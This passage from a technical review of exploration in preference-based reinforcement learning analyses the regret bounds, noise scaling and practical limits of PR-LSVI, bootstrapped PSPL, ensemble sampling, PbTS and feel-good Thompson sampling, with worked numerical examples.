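V̄_h(s) is the highest score in state s, and it becomes the regression target for step h − 1. When the agent has little data on a pair, it replaces the second term with a fixed value.

Finally, the agent runs the policy that picks the highest score at each step, runs the previous round's policy as the opponent, and decides whether to ask the judge. If it asks, it adds the answer to the data and updates V_t with the feature difference. M_h grows in every round because observing transitions doesn't require a judge. The agent updates M_h using only the new policy's run and discards the opponent's transitions.

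The regression targets contain fresh noise, so the agent must repeat the regressions over its whole history in every round. Zanette and colleagues give a running time of order d²AHK² for their version, over K episodes with A actions. With d = 10, A = 4, H = 10 and 10,000 episodes, that is 4 × 10¹¹ operations, which an ordinary computer can perform. PR-LSVI also has to fit a logistic regression in each round.

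### A reward for each step from answers about whole trajectories

PR-LSVI draws a parameter vector θ̃, which gives dynamic programming the reward ⟨θ̃, φ(s, a)⟩ it needs at every step. The covariance V_t⁻¹ correlates the errors at different steps in the way the comparisons imply. A bonus for the uncertainty of the whole trajectory would also match the information in the judge's answers, but it does not split into steps. A bonus based on visit counts for each state-action pair would apply to every step, but it would overstate what the agent knows.

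Suppose a policy always takes two steps, a and then b, each with its own feature, and the judge has compared its trajectory 99 times with one that contains neither. Every feature difference is (1, 1), so with λ = 1 the design matrix has 100 on the diagonal and 99 off it. With s_r = 1, the drawn rewards of a and b each have a spread of 0.71, but their sum has a spread of only 0.10. The noise in the two rewards almost cancels because the comparisons give a precise estimate of the total but no information about how it divides between the steps. If another policy could take a and skip b, its drawn value would often be high, and the agent would try it. Noise based on visit counts would give each step's reward a spread of 0.10, which is about seven times too small.

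The cancellation works only if the agent uses one draw of θ̃ for the whole episode. With a new draw at each step, the total would have a spread of 1.0 instead of 0.10, hardly less than without the 99 answers. The noise on continuation values can be fresh at each step, because the agent fits each step separately to transitions it has observed.

### Truncation instead of clipping

The proof needs large noise on the continuation values, which pushes the values of rarely tried state-action pairs far outside the possible range. In a problem with two states, two actions, two steps and rewards between 0 and 1 at each step, d = 4, κ = 9.5, and B = 4 after Wu and Sun's rescaling of the features. Without constants and logarithms, the theorem's s_v is then about 230, although no continuation value can exceed 1. The backward regressions would pass such values on to earlier steps.

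The usual remedy is clipping, which caps every value at the most reward that the remaining steps could give. Clipping is harmless for an optimistic agent because its bonus keeps every estimate above the true value, and the true value lies below the cap, so the clipped estimate never falls below the true value. With random noise, the estimate is above the true value only some of the time. Clipping then lowers the high draws and leaves the low ones unchanged, which pulls the values down on average.

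For example, suppose every step on a path earns the full reward, and the agent has fitted its values exactly and adds noise of equal size at each step. Without clipping, the total noise is symmetric, so the drawn value of the path is at least the true value half the time, however long the path is. With clipping at every step, this happens 38% of the time for two steps, 18% for ten and 5.6% for a hundred. The proof needs a probability that does not shrink with H. Zanette and colleagues, and Wu and Sun, conclude only that clipping does not fit this argument, and neither paper shows that it fails in practice.

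Zanette and colleagues replace clipping with a default value, and Wu and Sun adopt this method. The agent measures its uncertainty about a pair with feature vector φ by √(φᵀM_h⁻¹φ). If the uncertainty is above a cut-off α, the agent uses the default continuation value H − h, the most that the remaining steps can give. If it is below α/2, the agent uses the noisy fit. In between, the agent blends the two linearly to keep the value continuous, because the proof approximates the set of possible value functions by a finite grid.

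Optimism still holds because the default is never below the true continuation value. The choice between the default and the fitted value depends only on past visits, not on the current noise, so the remaining noise is still normally distributed.

The cut-off is about 1/(d^(5/2) H^(3/2) √(κ + B²)), which is strict. In the problem with two states and two actions, again ignoring constants and logarithms, the agent must visit a state-action pair more than 800,000 times before it relies fully on the noisy fit.

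### The regret bound

The theorem sets s_r to order √(d(κ + B²)) and s_v to order H^(3/2) d² √(κ + B²), up to logarithms. With high probability, the regret is then at most of order

threshold · T√d + √T · d³H^(5/2)√(κ + B²) + d^(17/2)H^(11/2)(κ + B²)^(3/2),

where the threshold is the level of disagreement above which the agent asks the judge. The number of questions is at most of order d⁴(κ + B²)²/threshold².

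Like the proof for Randomized Preference Optimization, this one compares gains over the opponent instead of values. Let V̄_t be the value that the agent computed for its new policy π_t, and let Ṽ_t be the value of the opponent π_{t−1} under the drawn reward and the true dynamics. The agent never computes Ṽ_t, which appears only in the proof. The loss of π_t is

V(best) − V(π_t) = {[V(best) − V(π_{t−1})] − [V̄_t − Ṽ_t]} + {[V̄_t − Ṽ_t] − [V(π_t) − V(π_{t−1})]}.

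The first pair of braces holds the pessimism term, and the second holds the estimation term.

Subtracting the opponent's value is necessary even though every term involving the opponent cancels. Comparisons cannot reveal a constant added to every trajectory's reward, so the drawn reward can be badly wrong about a single trajectory. After the subtraction, the reward error matters only through the difference between the two policies' features, which the comparisons do test.

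The pessimism term calls for the optimism argument for Gaussian draws, but now two kinds of noise have to be favourable. The reward noise must offset the error in the reward fit, which happens with probability at least 0.16. The continuation noise must offset the regression errors at all H steps. Those errors may all have the same sign and add up in proportion to H, while independent noise adds up only in proportion to √H. The agent therefore makes s_v larger than the regression error by a factor of √H, and the probability is again at least 0.16. The two events are independent, so a draw is optimistic in at least 2.5% of rounds. (Treating the two noises as one normal variable would raise this to 7.9%.)

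### How loose the factors are

The reward part of the estimation term contributes d^(3/2)√(κ + B²)√T to the regret. Learning the dynamics contributes much more:

| Source of the factor | Power of d | Power of H |
|---|---|---|
| Regression error relative to the range of values | 1 | 0 |
| Range of the drawn values | 1 | 1 |
| Extra width for optimism over H steps | 0 | 1/2 |
| Length of the noise vector | 1/2 | 0 |
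| Sum of uncertainties over steps and rounds | 1/2 | 1 |
| Total | 3 | 5/2 |

The range of the drawn values also contributes √(κ + B²), the most doubtful of the factors. With numerical rewards the range is about H, and the bound of Zanette and colleagues is of order d²H^(5/2)√K over K episodes (they write it as d²H²√T, where T is the number of steps). The best optimistic algorithm they compare with achieves d^(3/2)H²√K. PR-LSVI's bound is worse than that of the randomized algorithm for numerical rewards by a factor of d√(κ + B²), all of which comes from the range. Truncation limits only the continuation values, so nothing limits the drawn rewards of single steps.

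Some of that inflation looks justified. In the example with steps a and b, the reward of b alone and the continuation value after a stay uncertain no matter how often the judge compares the whole trajectory. But the proof assumes the largest possible uncertainty at every step and lets all H errors add up, which is probably too pessimistic. Wu and Sun acknowledge that the dependence on d and H may be loose.

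The bound also depends on H through κ. With H = 20 and rewards of up to 1 per step, √κ is about 22,000, while H^(5/2) is about 1,800. Lowering the exponent on H would therefore help little on long tasks unless the total reward has a narrow range.

The last term of the bound accounts for regret in the rounds where the agent uses default values. In the problem with d = 4, this term is about 760 million, even without constants and logarithms. Regret in that problem is at most 4 per round, so the bound becomes informative only after about 190 million rounds.

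The reward part of Wu and Sun's bound grows like d^(3/2), as does the bound in the 2025 follow-up by Schlaginhaufen and colleagues. The rest of Wu and Sun's bound comes from learning the dynamics, which Schlaginhaufen and colleagues leave to the planner and exclude from regret. The improvement they present, from d³ to d^(3/2), therefore doesn't show that the newer algorithm needs less experience overall. They note that they need no truncation, but the algorithm's clearer advantage is that it also covers nonlinear dynamics, provided that a planner with a guarantee exists.

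### Asking only when two draws disagree

After the two runs, the agent has a feature difference x. It asks the judge only if two independent reward draws θ₀ and θ₁ from N(θ̂, s_r² V_t⁻¹) would, on average, disagree enough about the pair:

E |⟨θ₀ − θ₁, x⟩| > threshold.

Wu and Sun suggest estimating the average from many draws, but when the noise is normal, the average equals (2/√π) · s_r · √(xᵀV_t⁻¹x), so the agent can compute it directly. PbTS, a Bayesian algorithm in the same paper, applies the rule to posterior draws, where no such formula is available.

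In the earlier example with policies A, B and C, suppose s_r = 1, λ = 1 and the threshold is 0.5. When A is first paired with B, the expected disagreement is 1.13, so the agent asks for a preference. After five answers, the expected disagreement has fallen to 0.46, and the agent stops asking about this pair. If C is then paired with B, the expected disagreement is 1.13 again, so the agent asks.

The rule measures disagreement about rewards but doesn't account for how predictable the judge's answer is. Suppose the gap between two trajectories is 8 under one draw and 12 under another. The difference of 4 would lead the agent to ask the judge, but it would learn almost nothing, because under both draws the better trajectory wins more than 99.9% of the time.

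Skipping a question adds little regret because the agent skips only when the uncertainty √(xᵀV_t⁻¹x) is at most 0.89 · threshold/s_r. A draw typically lies about s_r√d from the fit, so the error in the predicted gain is about threshold · √d. Over T rounds, these errors add up to the first term of the regret bound.

A similar count bounds the number of questions. Each question has an uncertainty above 0.89 · threshold/s_r, and the squared uncertainties sum to at most about d, up to logarithms. There are therefore at most about d · s_r²/threshold² questions, or d²(κ + B²)/threshold². This is smaller than the theorem's figure by a factor of d²(κ + B²), so the theorem's query bound also appears to be loose.

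### Trading regret against questions

If we keep only the dependence on T and the threshold, the regret is of order threshold · T + √T and the number of questions is of order 1/threshold². With T = 10,000 and a threshold of 0.01, both regret terms are 100 and the question bound is 10,000, or one question per round. Raising the threshold to 0.1 increases the first regret term to 1,000 and reduces the question bound to 100. These figures illustrate scaling and don't predict the actual regret or number of questions.

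No algorithm can improve on this trade-off between regret and questions in its dependence on T. Wu and Sun take the lower bound from Sekhari and colleagues (2023), who proved it for contextual dueling bandits, where the agent sees a situation, picks two options and learns which one wins. This is the single-step case of the present setting. Every algorithm has regret of at least order √T on some problem. If an algorithm guarantees regret of order T^(1−β) for some β > 0, it must ask at least order T^(2β) questions on some problem. With T = 10,000 and β = 1/4, these expressions give the example's regret of 1,000 and its 100 questions.

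The exponents match the number of questions needed to tell two similar options apart. If their rewards differ by a small amount g, the judge's answers are close to a coin flip, and the agent needs about 1/g² of them to find out which option is better. With far fewer, it will choose the worse option in a substantial share of the T rounds and lose about gT. If g = T^(−β), the loss is T^(1−β) and the agent needs T^(2β) questions to avoid it.

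### Using the method in practice

The main text of Wu and Sun's paper reports no experiments, and the prescribed noise would make PR-LSVI hard to use as written. For two features, B = 1, κ = 9.5, 10,000 rounds and a 5% failure probability, their formula gives s_r = 208, compared with a confidence radius of about 15 from Schlaginhaufen and colleagues.

With s_r = 208, the querying rule saves almost no queries. After the judge has compared the same pair of trajectories 10,000 times, the expected disagreement about it is still 2.3, although the rewards of two trajectories in this problem can differ by at most 2. With any threshold small enough to be useful, the agent would keep asking about the pair throughout those 10,000 comparisons. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues write that Wu and Sun do not address how to reduce the demand for feedback. The querying rule is meant to do that, but at the width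 the theorem requires, it would take far more than 10,000 rounds to have an effect.

An implementation would need much smaller values of s_r and s_v and a looser cut-off for the default values, and the theorem would no longer apply to it. There is some reason to expect that smaller noise could work, since RLSVI learned far faster than agents that explored through random actions in the experiments of Osband and colleagues. However, those agents received numerical rewards, so the experiments did not test the reward noise that PR-LSVI derives from comparisons of whole trajectories.

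## Refitting the reward model on a randomly perturbed preference history

PR-LSVI and Randomized Preference Optimization both fit a reward first and then add noise to it, so the designer has to choose the size of the noise. Another family of methods randomizes the training data instead. The agent randomly alters its record of past comparisons, fits the reward to the altered record, and acts on this perturbed refit as a Thompson sampler acts on a posterior draw. The refits vary little in directions of θ that the judge's answers determine well, so the shape of their spread comes from the data. The agent needs only a program that fits the reward, so the method also works for neural networks.

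The idea comes from the bootstrap, which statisticians have used since the late 1970s to estimate the error of a fit by refitting to resampled data and measuring how much the results vary. In *Perturbed-History Exploration in Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandits*, Kveton, Szepesvári and colleagues (2019) adapted it to exploration by mixing made-up random rewards into the agent's record. In *Ensemble Sampling*, Lu and Van Roy (2017) trained several models in parallel, each on its own noisy copy of the rewards, and picked one at random to act on in each round.

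### Linear regression, where a refit is an exact posterior draw

Suppose for the moment that the agent observes a number instead of a preference, y = ⟨θ, x⟩ plus normal noise of variance s². The prior on θ is normal with mean μ and covariance Λ⁻¹. For each past observation, the agent draws a number z from N(0, s²) and adds it to y. It also draws one vector θ⁰ from the prior. Then it minimizes

Σ (y + z − ⟨θ, x⟩)² / (2s²) + ½ (θ − θ⁰)ᵀ Λ (θ − θ⁰).

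The last term is the usual pull towards the prior, except that it pulls towards a random point instead of the prior mean. Setting the gradient to zero gives

θ̃ = C⁻¹ [ Λθ⁰ + Σ x (y + z)/s² ], with C = Λ + Σ x xᵀ/s².

This is a linear function of the normal variables θ⁰ and z, so θ̃ is normal too. Replacing θ⁰ with μ and z with 0 gives its mean, which is the posterior mean. The bracket has covariance Λ from the prior draw plus Σ x xᵀ/s² from the label noise, which sum to C. The covariance of θ̃ is therefore C⁻¹ C C⁻¹ = C⁻¹, the posterior covariance. So the refit is an exact posterior draw, provided the agent uses new noise in every round.

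For example, take a standard normal prior and ten observations that sum to 7, each with x = 1 and s = 1. Then θ̃ = (7 + θ⁰ + Σ z)/11, which has mean 0.64 and standard deviation 0.30, the same as the posterior. Without the prior draw θ⁰, the standard deviation would fall only slightly, to 0.29. But before the first observation it would be 0 instead of 1, so the agent would not explore.

*A Variational View on Bootstrap Ensembles as Bayesian Inference* (2020) demonstrates the same fact with trigonometric features. It starts 200 models at random draws from the prior and trains each on its own perturbed problem. The trained models are distributed like the true posterior.

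### Why comparisons break the exactness

The same recipe runs without trouble on comparisons. The agent adds noise z to each answer y, which is 0 or 1, and the refit solves

Σ x (y + z − σ(⟨θ, x⟩)) = Λ (θ − θ⁰).

The loss stays convex because y enters it linearly. But σ is nonlinear, so θ̃ is no longer a linear function of the noise, and the argument above fails. The right amount of noise is also unknown, because the variance of a judge's answer, σ(1 − σ), depends on the θ that the agent is trying to learn. This variance is 1/4 for an even pair and almost zero for a lopsided one, whereas in linear regression every observation has variance s².

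A natural choice is to set the variance of z to σ(1 − σ) at the current fit. In the one-parameter example, where A won seven comparisons out of ten, this variance is 0.23 per answer. About 14% of refits then give a negative θ, the same as under the exact posterior. If A had won all ten, 0.06% of refits would give a negative θ, compared with 0.24% under the exact posterior. The approximation is good in the middle of the distribution and worse in the tails.

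Kveton, Zaheer and colleagues (2020) prove a regret bound for this kind of refit in *Randomized Exploration in Generalized Linear Bandits*. With K options, the bound is of order d√(T log K), up to further logarithmic factors. Their agent makes one choice per round and observes its reward, so the proof doesn't cover comparisons of trajectories.

### Random weights in bootstrapped PSPL

Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Best Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Feedback*, perturb the weights of the comparisons instead of the answers. Their agent starts with offline comparisons from an imperfect judge, may then ask a limited number of questions, and is evaluated only on the quality of its final policy.

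Two parameters describe the judge. Deliberateness multiplies all reward differences, so a judge with zero deliberateness answers at random and one with very high deliberateness almost always picks the option it rates higher. Knowledgeability controls how close the judge's estimate of θ is to the true θ. An agent that knows both parameters can give less weight to a careless or badly informed judge.

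The exact algorithm, Posterior Sampling for Preference Learning (PSPL), explores like Dueling Posterior Sampling, with two independent draws per round, but uses the logistic model of the judge. The practical version replaces each draw with a perturbed refit:

1. Give each online round a weight that is 1 with probability 0.75 and 0 otherwise, written Bernoulli(0.75), and each offline comparison a Bernoulli(0.6) weight.
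2. Draw a reward vector from the prior, and a random offset between the judge's θ and the true one. These become the centres of the penalty terms.
3. Minimize the weighted loss jointly over the true θ, the judge's θ and the transition probabilities.

The agent does this twice per round with separate randomness, which gives the two policies that the judge compares.

The penalty as printed adds a prior draw to the prior mean. The draw already has that mean, so the formula counts the mean twice and is correct only when it is zero. The refit does not perturb the prior on the transitions, so a state-action pair that no online round has visited gets the same estimated transitions every time, whereas an exact sampler would vary them. The exact algorithm ends with the most probable parameters, but here the final policy comes from one more perturbed refit, so it carries exploration noise even though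 exploration is over.

An earlier algorithm, warmPref-PS, has the same structure. *Online Bandit Learning with Offline Preference Data for Improved RLHF* (Agnihotri, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2024) uses it in a bandit problem with numerical online feedback and offline comparisons. The refit adds N(0, 1) noise to the numerical rewards, as in the exact recipe, and puts Bernoulli(0.5) weights on the comparisons.

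### The spread that random weights produce

Neither paper calculates how much such refits vary, but a first-order expansion gives the answer for large samples. Let the weights w have mean m and variance v. Let θ̂ be the fit with all weights equal, and let g be the gradient of one comparison's loss at θ̂. These gradients sum to zero, because θ̂ minimizes the unweighted loss, so the gradient of the weighted loss at θ̂ is

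Σ w g = Σ (w − m) g.

The curvature of the weighted loss is about mC, where C = Σ σ′ x xᵀ is the curvature without weights. (The prior is negligible in large samples.) The refit therefore moves from θ̂ by about −(1/m) C⁻¹ Σ (w − m) g, and its covariance is

(v/m²) · C⁻¹ (Σ g gᵀ) C⁻¹.

Each g is x times the difference between the predicted and the actual answer. If the judge follows the Bradley–Terry model, the squared difference averages σ(1 − σ), which equals σ′. Then Σ g gᵀ is close to C, and the covariance reduces to (v/m²) C⁻¹. The posterior covariance in large samples is C⁻¹, so the refits have the right spread if the variance of the weights equals their squared mean.

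| Weight | v/m² | Spread relative to the posterior | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bernoulli(0.75) | 1/3 | 0.58 | PSPL, online rounds |
| Bernoulli(0.6) | 2/3 | 0.82 | PSPL, offline comparisons |
| Bernoulli(0.5) | 1 | 1 | warmPref-PS, offline comparisons |
| Exponential | 1 | 1 | an alternative for either |
| Resampling with replacement | about 1 | about 1 | ordinary bootstrap |

PSPL's refits vary too little to approximate posterior draws. On online data, they vary as if the judge had given every answer three times. Suppose a policy's estimated value is below the best policy's by two posterior standard deviations of the difference. Thompson sampling would rank it above the best policy in one draw out of 44, while refits with Bernoulli(0.75) weights would do so about once in 3,800. Exponential weights would fix this with no extra computation, since the refit is a weighted logistic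 regression in either case.

This may not have hurt the results. Agnihotri and colleagues report the Bernoulli probabilities that maximized performance, so wider draws presumably did worse in their tests. That fits the cart experiments with Randomized Preference Optimization, where draws far narrower than the theorem requires were enough. Wider draws may also have done worse because the final policy is noisy, and less noise in the last refit directly improves the policy being evaluated.

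The formula also covers judges who do not follow the Bradley–Terry model. If their answers are more consistent than the model predicts, the squared differences are smaller than σ′ and the refits are closer together. If their answers are more erratic, the refits spread out, but the posterior, which assumes the model is correct, does not widen in the same way. This is an argument for using random weights when the model of the judge is in doubt.

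Where the spread is right, refits can come close to exact sampling. Russo and colleagues tested the bootstrap on problems where exact Thompson sampling is feasible. With three actions and success-or-failure rewards it performed much like the exact method, and marginally better than the Laplace approximation. On route planning with correlated delays it was slightly worse than Gibbs sampling. Their version includes a prior draw, because they found that the plain bootstrap ignores the prior and grossly understates the uncertainty in early rounds. (Their printed formula weights the pull to the prior draw by the prior covariance, where a normal density needs half its inverse.)

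### Unanimous answers and untested directions

The expansion assumes plenty of data with some disagreement in it. If A has instead won all ten comparisons with B, reweighting the record still leaves only wins for A. Without a prior, every refit then gives θ its maximum allowed length, so the refits are all identical. With a standard normal prior, the refits compare with the exact posterior as follows.

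| Method | Spread of θ | Chance that θ is negative |
|---|---|---|
| Exact posterior | 0.66 | 0.24% |
| Bernoulli(0.75) weights, fixed prior centre | 0.13 | 0 |
| Bernoulli(0.75) weights and prior draws | 0.49 | 0.13% |
| Normal noise on the answers and prior draws | 0.70 | 0.06% |

In the second row, the refits differ only because the number of comparisons with weight 1 varies. Reweighting cannot produce a loss that the judge never gave, so an agent that relied on reweighting alone would never choose B again. The prior draws restore most of the spread among the refits.

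Prior draws matter even more for directions that the judge has never tested. In the example with policies A, B and C, A beat B in 72 of 99 comparisons and nobody has compared C with either. No past comparison involves the second feature, so without prior draws every refit sets θ₂ to the prior mean of zero. The drawn reward of A is then practically always higher than C's, and the agent never runs C. With standard normal prior draws, θ₂ has a standard deviation of 1 and the agent runs C in 18% of rounds, as Thompson sampling does.

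Exploration of new directions therefore depends entirely on the prior. If the designer gave θ₂ a prior spread of 0.1 instead of 1, the agent would practically never run C, however long it trained. The prior's influence fades only along directions where data accumulate.

### What the theorem and the experiments cover

The regret theorem for PSPL applies to the exact algorithm. For a fixed offline dataset and a problem with S states, A actions and H steps, it bounds the final policy's shortfall after K online rounds at order √(S²AH³/K), up to logarithmic factors. The proof requires that the sampled parameters have the same distribution as the true ones given the data, which holds for exact posterior draws but not for perturbed refits. For warmPref-PS, Agnihotri and colleagues likewise prove a bound only for exact draws and describe analyzing the refits as challenging.

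The offline-data part of PSPL's bound also looks too good. It multiplies the regret by the square root of a factor that shrinks exponentially with the number of offline comparisons. For 1,000 comparisons from a nearly faultless judge, that factor is about 10⁻¹⁰⁸, so the agent would not need to ask any questions. The factor depends on the number of comparisons, the judge and the smallest reward gap within a pair, but not on which states the trajectories visit. A thousand comparisons between bad trajectories cannot identify the best policy. The proof appears to treat every state on the best policy's path as present in nearly every preferred trajectory, which is a strong assumption about data collection.

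The main experiments use RiverSwim and MountainCar, the chain and car-in-a-valley tasks on which Novoseller and colleagues tested Dueling Posterior Sampling. Averaged over five runs, bootstrapped PSPL had lower regret than Dueling Posterior Sampling and the optimistic algorithm from *Dueling RL*. Agnihotri and colleagues present these results only as plots. PSPL and Dueling Posterior Sampling started from 1,000 offline comparisons, while the optimistic algorithm received none because it cannot use them. PSPL's regret fell with more offline data and with a more deliberate and more knowledgeable judge. It still beat the baselines when the agent had wrong values for the judge's parameters, or when the judge always picked the option with the higher score.

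In the comparison with the baselines, the judge's deliberateness was 10, so a trajectory whose reward is higher by 0.5 wins 99.3% of the time. When answers about clearly different trajectories are this close to unanimous, random weights add little, and most of the randomness comes from the prior draws. The paper does not report a run without weights or without prior draws, so the plots don't show how much each contributes. They also don't show how much better PSPL would do with exact posterior draws.

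The warmPref-PS experiments are smaller, with ten options, four features and 100 rounds. Even five offline comparisons from a mediocre judge cut regret by 25% to 50%. This shows the value of the offline data more than the quality of the sampler.

The largest experiment uses Pick-a-Pic, a dataset of more than 500,000 human preferences between pairs of generated images. Each trajectory is the 50 denoising steps that produce an image. Its features are a score for how well the finished image matches the prompt, the size of the noise predicted at each step, and the step number. The step numbers have the same sum for every image, so only the first two features can affect a comparison.

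This experiment does not test perturbed refits, because the agent makes none. A neural network outputs a mean and a spread for each denoising step, and noise of that spread stands in for posterior sampling. In the online phase, a weighted sum of two automatic image scorers replaces human judges and provides preferences without error. The same sum measures the quality of the result. PSPL's images scored higher than those of Dueling Posterior Sampling on the example prompts, with about the same training time (3.7 hours versus 3.5).

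### Coin-flip answers and noisy utilities

Made-up data can add the uncertainty that reweighting cannot. The approach of Kveton and colleagues carries over to comparisons if the agent adds, for each real answer, a second answer about the same pair, decided by a fair coin flip. In the example with seven wins out of ten, the altered record has 20 answers, of which 12 favour A on average. The estimate of θ falls from 0.85 to about 0.41, and its spread is about half that of the posterior. Halving both does not change which policy is best. About 11% of refits favour B (counting ties as half), against 9% for a posterior with a flat prior.

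If A has won all ten comparisons, the coin flips add about five losses, give or take two, so the refits vary even though the judge always chose A.

This approach shrinks reward gaps unevenly. A win rate of 60% becomes 55%, which halves the gap from 0.41 to 0.20, but a win rate of 95% becomes 72.5%, which cuts the gap from 2.9 to 1.0. With several features, this can tilt the estimated θ away from its true direction. Coin flips about pairs the judge has already seen also provide no information about C, so the agent would still need prior draws or made-up comparisons between new pairs.

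CoLSTIM, an algorithm by Bengs, Saha and Hüllermeier (2022) in *Stochastic Contextual Dueling Bandits under Linear Stochastic Transitivity Models*, perturbs the estimated reward of each option rather than the preference history. The Bradley–Terry model is equivalent to a judge who adds independent Gumbel noise to each option's reward and picks the option with the larger sum. CoLSTIM likewise adds noise of this type to its own estimates, scaled by the uncertainty about each option's features, and selects the option with the highest noisy estimate. It then chooses the opponent optimistically, as the option that might plausibly beat the first by the most. Its regret is of order √(dT), up to logarithms.

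That bound has a better dependence on d than the bounds for trajectories, but it applies to an agent that picks from a list of options in a single step. If every trajectory had its own noise, the noise would not split into a sum over steps, and dynamic programming would fail as it does with an uncertainty bonus. A perturbed refit avoids this problem because it puts the randomness in θ, and any θ gives a reward at every step.

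### Ensembles of models kept across rounds

Bootstrapped PSPL solves two fitting problems over its whole record in every round, so its computation per round grows with the record. Ensemble sampling, as described in *An Analysis of Ensemble Sampling* (Qin, Wen and colleagues, 2022), instead starts with M models drawn from the prior. In each round the agent picks one at random, acts on it, and updates all M with the new observation plus a separate random perturbation for each model. With linear rewards and normal noise, the computation per update does not grow with the record.

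The drawback is that the models keep their noise. Lu and Van Roy point out that the scheme gives exact posterior samples when the sequence of actions is fixed in advance. A learning agent chooses its actions using the models, so past noise influences which data it collects. If the noise in one model makes A look bad, the agent avoids A when it acts on that model, and so collects less of the data that would have corrected the error. Conditional on the record, the stored noise no longer has the distribution from which the agent drew it. Fresh refits avoid the problem because their noise is independent of everything in the record.

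A small ensemble also offers few alternatives. Suppose again that a policy looks best in one posterior draw out of 44. With fresh draws, the agent would try it after 44 rounds on average. With ten models, there is a 79% chance that none of them ranks it first, and the agent will then never try it unless relevant data arrive. A finite ensemble always has total variation distance 1 from a continuous posterior, so it cannot satisfy a proof that requires this distance to be small. *Scalable Exploration via Ensemble++* (2024) reports that a 2022 analysis needed an ensemble size proportional to the number of rounds times the number of options to match the √T regret of Thompson sampling in linear bandits. With 10,000 rounds and ten options, that is on the order of 100,000 models. Only the proof requires this many, and moderate ensembles do well in practice.

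With neural networks, the agent cannot add a prior draw by moving the centre of a simple penalty, because nobody knows a good prior over network weights. A common substitute is a prior function, a randomly initialized network that stays fixed and whose output is added to that of the trained network. Each model in the ensemble has a different prior function, and training cancels the differences only where there are data. Dwaracherla, Wen and colleagues (2022), in *Ensembles for uncertainty estimation*, show that prior functions can significantly improve an ensemble's joint predictions. Bootstrapping the data helps further if the amount of noise varies across inputs, as it does in comparisons, where some pairs are near coin flips and others nearly certain. Methods such as Ensemble+ and EpiNet lack the regret guarantees that exist for linear models, according to *Scalable Exploration via Ensemble++*.

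*Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues, 2024) uses an ensemble of reward networks to choose which of a language model's responses a judge should compare. The language model writes several candidate responses to each prompt. The agent picks a reward network at random and selects the response that network scores highest, then repeats this until it gets a different response, and asks the judge to compare the two. The reward networks are small and take the language model's internal representation of the text as input, so running several adds little computation.

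This agent reached a given quality with far fewer questions than agents that chose pairs without exploring deliberately. It also outperformed an agent that explored by picking randomly among responses that scored highly under a single reward estimate. That supports the ensemble, since the second agent also used randomness but had no estimate of its uncertainty. The judge was simulated with a larger language model, so the result does not show how well the method handles human inconsistencies that the simulation lacks. The experiment measured quality by selecting the best response from a list and did not train the language model on the learned reward.

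## Choosing the distribution to sample from, and its regret bounds

Perturbed refits and Gaussian draws both approximate samples from a posterior, but the designer can also choose a different distribution to sample from. Regret proofs for the plain posterior usually assume that the true reward was drawn from the prior. A modified posterior that gives more weight to parameters predicting high reward has a regret guarantee without that assumption. For learning from comparisons, the proof covers only agents that make one choice per round.

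### Sampling from the plain posterior

PbTS (preference-based Thompson sampling) is the Bayesian algorithm of Wu and Sun. It starts from a prior over reward functions and a separate prior over transition probabilities, and neither has to be linear. In each round the agent

1. multiplies the reward prior by the probability of every answer so far, and the transition prior by the probability of every observed move;
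2. draws one reward function and one set of transition probabilities from these posteriors;
3. plans the best policy for the draw and runs it, along with the previous round's policy;
4. decides whether to ask the judge by PR-LSVI's rule, with posterior reward draws in place of Gaussian ones.

Up to logarithmic factors, the expected regret is at most of order

threshold · T + H² · E_P · √(T log N_P) + κ · E_R · √(T log N_R).

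The second term comes from learning the transitions and the third from learning the reward. N_P and N_R are the sizes of the transition and reward model classes, where size is roughly the number of functions needed to approximate every member closely. For a linear reward with d features, log N_R is about d.

E_P and E_R are eluder dimensions, which measure how long a learner can keep meeting examples that the earlier ones did not prepare it for. For a class of reward functions, the eluder dimension is the length of the longest sequence of trajectory pairs in which, for each pair, two functions in the class nearly agree on all the earlier pairs but clearly disagree on this one. With d linear features it is about d, because comparisons in d independent directions determine the reward everywhere. If the class instead contains every function that is zero except on one of a million trajectories,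 the dimension can be nearly a million, and the bound is useless for any realistic number of rounds.

For linear rewards, the third term becomes κd^(3/2)√T. The bound for Randomized Preference Optimization has √κ in place of κ, which is about 55 times smaller when the reward gap reaches 8. PbTS covers far more model classes, including rewards that depend on the whole trajectory and do not split into per-step rewards, but nobody knows an efficient way to plan for those.

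The pessimism term averages to zero when the truth comes from the prior and the posterior draws are exact, so the proof needs no optimistic draws. On average, the regret is then the sampled model's error about the policy that the agent ran. Wu and Sun can also subtract the opponent's reward error, as the analysis of PR-LSVI does. This doesn't change the average, because the opponent was fixed before the draw and the sampled and true rewards give it the same expected value. The true reward lies with high probability in a set of rewards that fit the past answers about as well as the best fit does, so the sampled reward lies there with the same probability. All of these steps require draws from the exact posterior.

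### What an average over the prior leaves out

The expectation in this bound averages over the prior as well as over the randomness in the agent's interaction. If the Bayesian regret is R, the agent's expected regret can exceed 100R only on a set of true rewards with prior probability at most 1%, but the theorem gives no useful limit for rewards in that set. It also gives no useful limit if the chosen prior does not describe how the true reward was generated. A worst-case, or frequentist, bound must hold for every true reward in the class.

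*Feel-Good Thompson Sampling for Contextual Bandits and Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, 2021) shows that the difference can be large, using an example with two actions and N equally likely models. Action 1 earns 0.5 under every model. Action 2 earns 1 under the first model and at most 0.4 under each of the others. If the first model is true, the agent should always take action 2, but a Thompson sampler takes it only when it draws the first model, which has probability 1/N. Taking action 1 doesn't help the sampler identify the true model, because all the models predict the same result for that action.

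Zhang proves that the Thompson sampler's expected regret after T rounds with N models is at least 0.5T(1 − 1/N)^T. With a million models and a million rounds, that is about 184,000. Other algorithms have worst-case regret of order √(KT log N) with K actions, which is about 5,300 here before constants. However, if one try of action 2 reveals its value, the Thompson sampler's total Bayesian regret, which averages over the prior, stays below 1 however long the agent runs, because the model on which the sampler fails has a prior probability of only one in a million.

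The agent has the same problem when it learns from comparisons. As long as both policies choose action 1, the judge compares that action with itself. Perturbing the data does not help, because no change to the data about action 1 can distinguish between models that agree on that action. Zhang notes this for refits with numerical rewards.

### The feel-good term

Zhang remedies this by adding a bonus to the log posterior. For each past round, a model's bonus is λ times the highest reward it predicts for any action available in that round, up to a cap. In the example, the first model predicts 1 and the others predict 0.5, so the first model's log odds against the others rise by λ/2 per round even while the agent learns nothing. With a million rounds and λ = 1/√T = 0.001, the first model is as probable as all the others together after about 27,600 rounds. By then the agent has almost certainly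 tried action 2, and its regret is less than 14,000.

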